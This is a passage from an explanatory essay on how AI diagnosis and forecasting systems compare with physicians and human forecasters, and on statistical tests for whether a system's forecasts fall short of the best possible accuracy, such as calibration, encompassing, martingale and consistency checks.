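The published reports don't contain results for every test a judge might order. At first the Gatekeeper answered that these results were unavailable, but this revealed which tests the original doctors had considered unnecessary, so the researchers had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

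An invented result can make the diagnosis too easy even if it doesn't reveal the answer. The Gatekeeper has the diagnosis, so a test for some other disease will usually be negative. In a real clinic, the test may be unavailable, take a week or give a misleading result. The lowest possible error is therefore probably smaller in the simulation than in a hospital.

The physicians used the same Gatekeeper, so this affects everyone's score and favors whoever orders more tests. But more testing doesn't explain the AI's lead, because one configuration in the preprint diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400 per case, less than the physicians' $2,963.

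The AI grader is probably not the explanation either, although it used the same o3 model as MAI-DxO. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 answers, half from the AI and half from humans. They disagreed with five of the grader's decisions, four of which had been too strict.

### The doctors were not specialists

Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They would normally refer a patient with a mysterious cancer to an oncologist. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the 2026 study also didn't include specialists working together.

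Nori and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They argue that no single doctor could master the full range of the cases, and they ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The published comparison is relevant to a patient in a remote area who can see only one generalist, but a claim that AI is better than the best human judgment should be tested against a team.

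The published diagnoses generally come from the hospitals that treated the patients, so teams of doctors had already solved these cases. Those teams had much more time than a 12-minute exercise allows, and nobody knows how many similar patients they failed to diagnose. A fair test would have specialist teams and the AI diagnose the same new patients before anyone knew the answers.

### Results from real care

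A more accurate AI system helps patients only if it changes what doctors do. In an earlier study of the six diagnostic puzzles mentioned above, doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% for doctors with ordinary resources, even though GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

The largest randomized evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where the AI is a specialized program that reads images. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, the program estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and usually only high-risk mammograms went to two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

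Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This showed that the AI procedure was not worse by the trial's standard, but the lower rate could be due to chance.

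In a 2025 study at ordinary clinics in Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians, some of whom had a language model that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But those clinicians' patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. In both Sweden and Kenya, AI improved the medical staff's work, though a benefit to patients' health remained unproven.

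MAI-DxO has not yet had such a test. Microsoft has announced a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study does not appear to have any published results.

### Which of the four claims hold in which setting?

The first claim, that AI is better than a typical person, is well supported on hard published cases if the typical person is a generalist. The gap is too large for grading errors or the doctors' lack of reference books to explain. The second claim, that AI is better than the best individuals, is not established. MAI-DxO scored about twice as high as the best of the 21 generalists in the preprint, but no specialists took part. The third claim, that AI is better than the best human aggregate, is untested.

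The evidence for the first claim is weaker for emergency patients. The o1 model did better than two internists early in the visit, when all three had only written notes to work from, and roughly equaled the better internist on admission. Microsoft's larger lead on typical emergency cases comes from a simulation. Neither study tested the best emergency doctors or a team.

The breast screening and Nairobi clinic studies compared medical staff who had AI with staff who didn't. They support using AI as an aid, but they don't support any of the four claims, which are about the AI's own judgment.

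No evidence from any of these settings supports the fourth claim, that AI is near the ceiling, and the results on the journal's cases are evidence against it. Doctors eventually identified the disease in every one of those cases, and the simulation supplied the results of any test the system ordered. MAI-DxO got 17% of the cases wrong, and apart from mistakes in the published diagnoses and the grading, most of those errors were therefore avoidable.

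## Which tests show that a system is near the limit?

A judge at the limit gives a forecast f equal to p on every question, where p is the probability of the event given the information set. Its errors, Y − p, then average zero in every group of questions that anyone could pick out with that information. If something in the information set predicts a judge's errors, the judge could have scored better by using it. Researchers can therefore look for a shortfall without knowing p, by searching the information set for anything that predicts the errors.

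Let g be any quantity that the judge could calculate from the available information, and suppose the judge adds a small multiple c of it to every forecast. The expected Brier score changes by

c²E[g²] − 2cE[g(Y − f)].

When c is small enough, c² is negligible, so some value of c improves the score unless E[g(Y − f)] is zero. The best value improves it by (E[g(Y − f)])²/E[g²]. Such tests can prove that a system falls short of the ceiling but not that it has reached it, because there is always another g to try. They also assume the recorded outcomes are correct and the system hasn't seen them.

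### Does adding another forecast help?

One candidate for g is somebody else's forecast. Economists call this a forecast encompassing test. The researcher collects a second set of forecasts for the same questions and finds the weight λ that gives

(1 − λ) × system's forecast + λ × second forecast

the best score. If the system already makes full use of the information, the best λ is zero. The researcher has to check the result on new questions, because a weight chosen to fit one set of questions almost always improves the score on that set.

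In the running example, the lowest possible score is 0.17, and a system whose forecasts are off by 0.1 in a random direction scores 0.18. If a second forecaster is equally noisy but its errors are independent, averaging the two forecasts halves the variance of the error from 0.01 to 0.005, so the average scores 0.175. This gain of 0.005 is evidence of noise that could not be detected from the system's score alone. It is only half of the avoidable error, because the average is still noisy.

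Averaging two forecasts can fail to reveal errors that the forecasters share. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average scores 0.17 + 0.01(1 + r)/2. With r = 0.8 this is 0.179, a gain of only 0.001, which would take thousands of questions to detect. With r = 1 the forecasts are identical and averaging gains nothing, although both forecasters are as noisy as before. Two language models trained on similar text and given the same news may have errors almost this closely correlated, so a forecast from people or from a statistical model makes a stronger test.

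In the 2025 test described earlier, Alur and colleagues combined their AI forecaster with market prices. The best blend gave the AI a third of the weight (95% confidence interval 12% to 47%) and scored 0.106, compared with 0.126 for the AI alone and 0.111 for the market alone. So someone who could see both forecasts could have avoided at least 0.020 of the AI's error and at least 0.005 of the market's. The researchers left out one question at a time when choosing the weight. Each market supplied five questions with the same answer, so the omitted question was not entirely new, but this probably matters little because there was only one weight to choose.

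On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the same system passed. Blending its forecasts with the market price gave a score of 0.079, slightly worse than the AI's own 0.075. But the AI already had the price on these questions, and without it the system scored 0.085. The test was also small, and the confidence interval for the AI's weight ran from 42% to 100%, so the best blend may give the price more than half of the weight.

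A second forecaster can add information even if it is the less accurate of the two. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about the patient, to estimate how dangerous the bleeding is. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

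To find out whether the doctors still noticed something that the nine facts left out, the researchers used this procedure:

1. Pair up patients who are as similar as possible on the nine facts.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the errors.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors had used only the nine facts, the swaps would have made no difference on average. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, a swap changed the number of errors in 44 pairs and increased it in 42 of those (p < 0.001). The doctors may have asked, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score ignores.

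This failure proves that the score lacks information, but not that its nine facts are combined badly, because the doctors had more information. A test of how well a system uses its information must give the second forecaster the same evidence.

### Can anything predict the errors?

Checking calibration is the simplest way to look for predictable errors, since it tries to predict them from the forecasts alone. It identifies the erratic judge in the running example but not the judge who always says 0.7, whose errors are predictable only to someone who can tell the two kinds of question apart. A broader test is to train a second model on half of the questions to predict the system's errors from the topic, the time horizon or anything else known in advance. If the second model's corrections improve the system's score on the other half, some of the system's errors were predictable.

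Language models hedge by stating probabilities too close to 50%, a predictable error that is easy to correct. Alur and colleagues describe forecasts of about 60% where roughly 85% would have been right. They corrected this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. They took √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to their questions. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction reduced the error for the average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so at least 0.006 of the error was predictable from the forecasts alone.

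The superforecasters failed the same test. Their median forecasts scored 0.1110 on these questions, and a multiplier of 1.72 improved them most. The corrected median was still worse than the AI's 0.1076, so the correction improved the score by less than 0.0034. Part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose 1.72 using the same questions. Still, the gain suggests that the superforecasters' median was also short of the limit.

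*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports similar caution in models that could see market prices. For most events, the models stayed further from certainty than the market did. But the comparison includes only outcomes that happened, and for those a higher probability always looks better. To show that the caution was a mistake, one would also have to include the outcomes that didn't happen.

### Calibration in many groups at once

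*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, a formal standard for testing whether forecasts contain predictable errors. The tester specifies groups, which may overlap. In every group, among members given a forecast of v, the share of yes outcomes must be within a small margin of v. If forecasts fail, the paper's method can correct them without making them less accurate overall.

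The groups must be ones that somebody could have identified beforehand, because with hindsight one can find a group on which any given forecaster did badly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a city where each of ten days has an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecast put the chance of rain far too high on the two sunny days. But nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny, so this is no evidence against the forecaster.

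Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a related test as a guessing game. A medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with an outcome attached to each. The outcomes are either real or simulated, and in the simulation a patient with a predicted 70% chance survives with probability 70%. Let A be any procedure that looks at a case and returns 1 or 0. The program's predictions are *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every A in the set of procedures that the board may use,

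|P(A = 1 with real outcomes) − P(A = 1 with simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small margin. Take the judge who always says 0.7, and let A return 1 if a case belongs to the 0.9 group and the outcome is yes. With real outcomes this happens 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, and with simulated ones 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time. The difference of 10 points exposes the judge.

The board's chances also depend on what access it has. It may have only the files and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each patient. With more access, it could run the program on any patient or read the code. Dwork and colleagues show that passing when the board sees the predictions is essentially the same as multicalibration. Passing when the board can run the program is much more demanding. They argue that auditors should therefore be able to run the program, instead of seeing only a list of past predictions.

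A pass is always relative to the tests the auditor tried. Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example in which each patient's file completely determines whether the patient survives, but the pattern is like a code that no feasible amount of computing can break. If half the patients survive, a program that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone will pass every test that anyone could carry out. Its Brier score is 0.25, while the lowest possible score given the files is zero.

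### Do forecasts change in a predictable direction?

Forecasters often update their forecasts, and this allows a test that doesn't need outcomes. Let f₁ be today's forecast and f₂ tomorrow's forecast for the same event. If both make perfect use of the information available at the time, then

E[f₂ given today's information] = f₁.

Future revisions to a forecast should average zero, because a forecaster who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

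Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance the day before a debate, and plans to say 80% if the debate goes well and 40% if it goes badly. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average of tomorrow's forecasts is 60%, which matches today's forecast, as it should. But if the debate has a 75% chance of going well, the average is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, and the forecaster should say 70% now.

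Most revisions to a sound forecast may still go in the same direction. If a strike has a 10% chance of starting in each of the next two weeks, the chance that it starts within the two weeks is 19%. Nine times out of ten, the first week is quiet and the right forecast drops by 9 points to 10%. One time in ten, the strike starts that week and the forecast jumps by 81 points to 100%. The average change is zero, so a researcher needs many questions before treating a downward drift as a fault.

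*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the condition to language models. It compares a model's early forecast with the one it gives after more reasoning or evidence, and fits a line that predicts the change from the early forecast. If forecasts of 80% rise to 86% on average and forecasts of 20% fall to 14%, the slope is 0.2. A positive slope suggests that the model is reinforcing its first opinion instead of responding to the evidence. Because the changes are predictable, at least one of the two sets of forecasts must be wrong, but we need outcomes to tell whether the early ones were too close to 50% or the later ones too far from it.

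Noise has the opposite effect. If the erratic judge answers the same questions twice with no news in between, a high first answer is often high by chance, so the second tends to be lower and the slope is −0.2. The two effects can cancel in a system with both faults, so a slope of zero doesn't show that a system is free of them.

The size of the revisions gives a stricter check. The martingale condition implies that

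E[(f₂ − f₁)²] = E[f₁(1 − f₁)] − E[f₂(1 − f₂)],

so forecasts should move only as much as uncertainty falls. In the debate with equal chances, both sides are 0.04. A forecaster who goes back and forth between 55% and 65% for weeks keeps adding to the left side while the uncertainty stays about the same. But someone who says 50% every day and ignores the news has no revisions at all, and so passes both versions of the test.

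### Does the system contradict itself?

An even simpler check is to ask the system the same question again. Single runs of Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1182 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. By the averaging formula given earlier, this improvement implies that runs on the same question typically differed from their mean by about 7 percentage points. A system that averages many runs will mostly pass this check, but it may still make the same mistake every time.

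Rewording a question tests a system further, because the answer should not change. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several versions of each question. For 12.5% of the questions, two versions received answers more than 20 points apart. The researchers also repeated questions without changing the wording, and found that randomness could explain less than a fifth of these large differences and that the rest came from the wording.

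A forecaster's answers to related questions must also be compatible. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured contradictions by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. The researchers tried ten such checks on several models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, which newer models have long since replaced. They counted a contradiction as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

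| Check | What must hold | o1-mini's failures, questions from forecasting sites | o1-mini's failures, questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording | Both versions get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conditions | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

When forecasts contradict each other, we can also calculate a minimum for the error that was avoidable. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60% has forecast the same event twice, at 50% and 40%. Answering 45% both times would lower the average squared error by 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. The contradiction doesn't show which of the two answers was worse.

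Consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship depended on the check. Results on the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.69 to 0.92. For the check on opposites, the correlation was about 0.6 on questions from forecasting sites but negative on questions from news. Paleka and colleagues point out that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

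Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's answers so that they contradicted each other less, but the adjusted forecasts were no better. Improving one kind of consistency may not help with another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, large contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

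A perfectly consistent system can still be badly wrong. A system that gives 50% for every question passes seven of the ten checks. More realistically, a system might trust a misleading poll and give a candidate an 80% chance when the evidence supports 50%. If it then works out the chances of every appointment and tax law consistently from that figure, it passes every logical check, but its expected score on the election is 0.09 worse than a 50% forecast would get.

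### When separate systems agree

Judges who use the same information perfectly must give the same probabilities. Equal scores are not enough, since the two noisy forecasters in the running example both score 0.18 but differ by 20 percentage points on half the questions. Researchers should therefore compare the forecasts question by question. Averaging the two forecasts would improve the score by a quarter of their average squared difference.

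Agreement between systems is good evidence of a limit only if they would otherwise have made different mistakes. Levy trained three sizes of the language model Qwen to match prices on the prediction market Polymarket, and gave them all the same short news summaries. Training reduced their scores on a logarithmic penalty, where lower is better, from about 1.66 to 0.42 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from about 0.98 to 0.31 for the one with 3 billion, and from about 1.00 to 0.41 for the one with 7 billion. Levy concludes that size no longer mattered because the information in the summaries had become the bottleneck.

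That is plausible, but the models came from one family, were given the same summaries and were trained on the same prices. Repeated runs also varied a lot, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of model size. The models also shared errors. One summary wrongly implied that an event had already happened, and a model gave it a probability of 100% while the market price was below 1%. Comparing the models would not have revealed this error. When Levy supplied longer summaries, the larger model Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the small ones, so any limit applied only to the short summaries.

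*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes eight systems that agreed but had not reached the limit. The systems had learned from the same 224,316 chest X-rays and done well in a public competition. On 500 new X-rays, they detected collapsed lungs about as well as three radiologists did. All eight reported a collapsed lung in 148 patients. The published percentages imply that a panel of other radiologists found the condition in 106 of these patients and not in the other 42. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42.

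The three radiologists also missed some patients who did have the condition. They were right about 107, 97 and 107 of the 148 patients, compared with 106 for the systems, so replacing the systems' answers with any one radiologist's would have gained at most one more correct answer. But the radiologists' answers were still informative. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of the patients had the condition, and when that radiologist said no, 49% did. Using these two probabilities instead of 72% for everyone would lower the Brier score in this group from about 0.20 to 0.19. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so the systems had missed something in the images. Some of what they missed may just be a habit that radiologists share, since radiologists also supplied the reference answers.

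### What a fair comparison with people requires

None of these tests can show that a system is better than people. Leela, a chess program that gives grandmasters a head start, is far better than any human but still far from perfect. Fluri and colleagues checked it for contradictions by rotating or mirroring 200,000 positions without pawns, which changes nothing about the game. In 0.6% of cases, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also found a position where it put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, then put them at 0% once Black had made that move.

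To show that a system is better than people, a test must give both the same questions, so that the unavoidable error cancels out in the comparison. Both need the same information and the same deadline, and neither should see the other's forecasts. The human forecast should be the best available aggregate. The organizers should choose both sides, and the method for combining forecasts, before anyone knows the outcomes.

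The spring 2026 season of FutureEval came close to this design. After the official comparison between ten Pros and ten bots, Metaculus also tried other bot team sizes. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2 against the Pros. A team of four did best, but the differences were too small to be meaningful. Reporting the best of these scores as the official result would have unfairly favored the bots. One weakness is that the bots answered at the end of the three-day period, so Pros who had finished early may have worked from older news.

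The median may also not be the best way to combine the human forecasts. Alur and colleagues improved the superforecasters' median by moving it away from 50%, and the same correction might improve the Pros' median. If organizers allow such a correction for the AI, they should apply it to the human forecasts too.

The same forecasts could also be combined to test whether either team is at the limit. If a blend of the Pros' and the bots' forecasts beat both teams on new questions, each team's forecasts would have lacked information that the other's contained, and neither team could be at the limit. If adding the bots' forecasts improved the Pros' forecasts, but adding the Pros' forecasts didn't improve the bots', the Pros would have nothing to add. That would be a stronger result than a better average score, because a less accurate forecaster can still have useful information. The emergency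 doctors were less accurate than a simple rule, yet they had noticed things that the rule left out.
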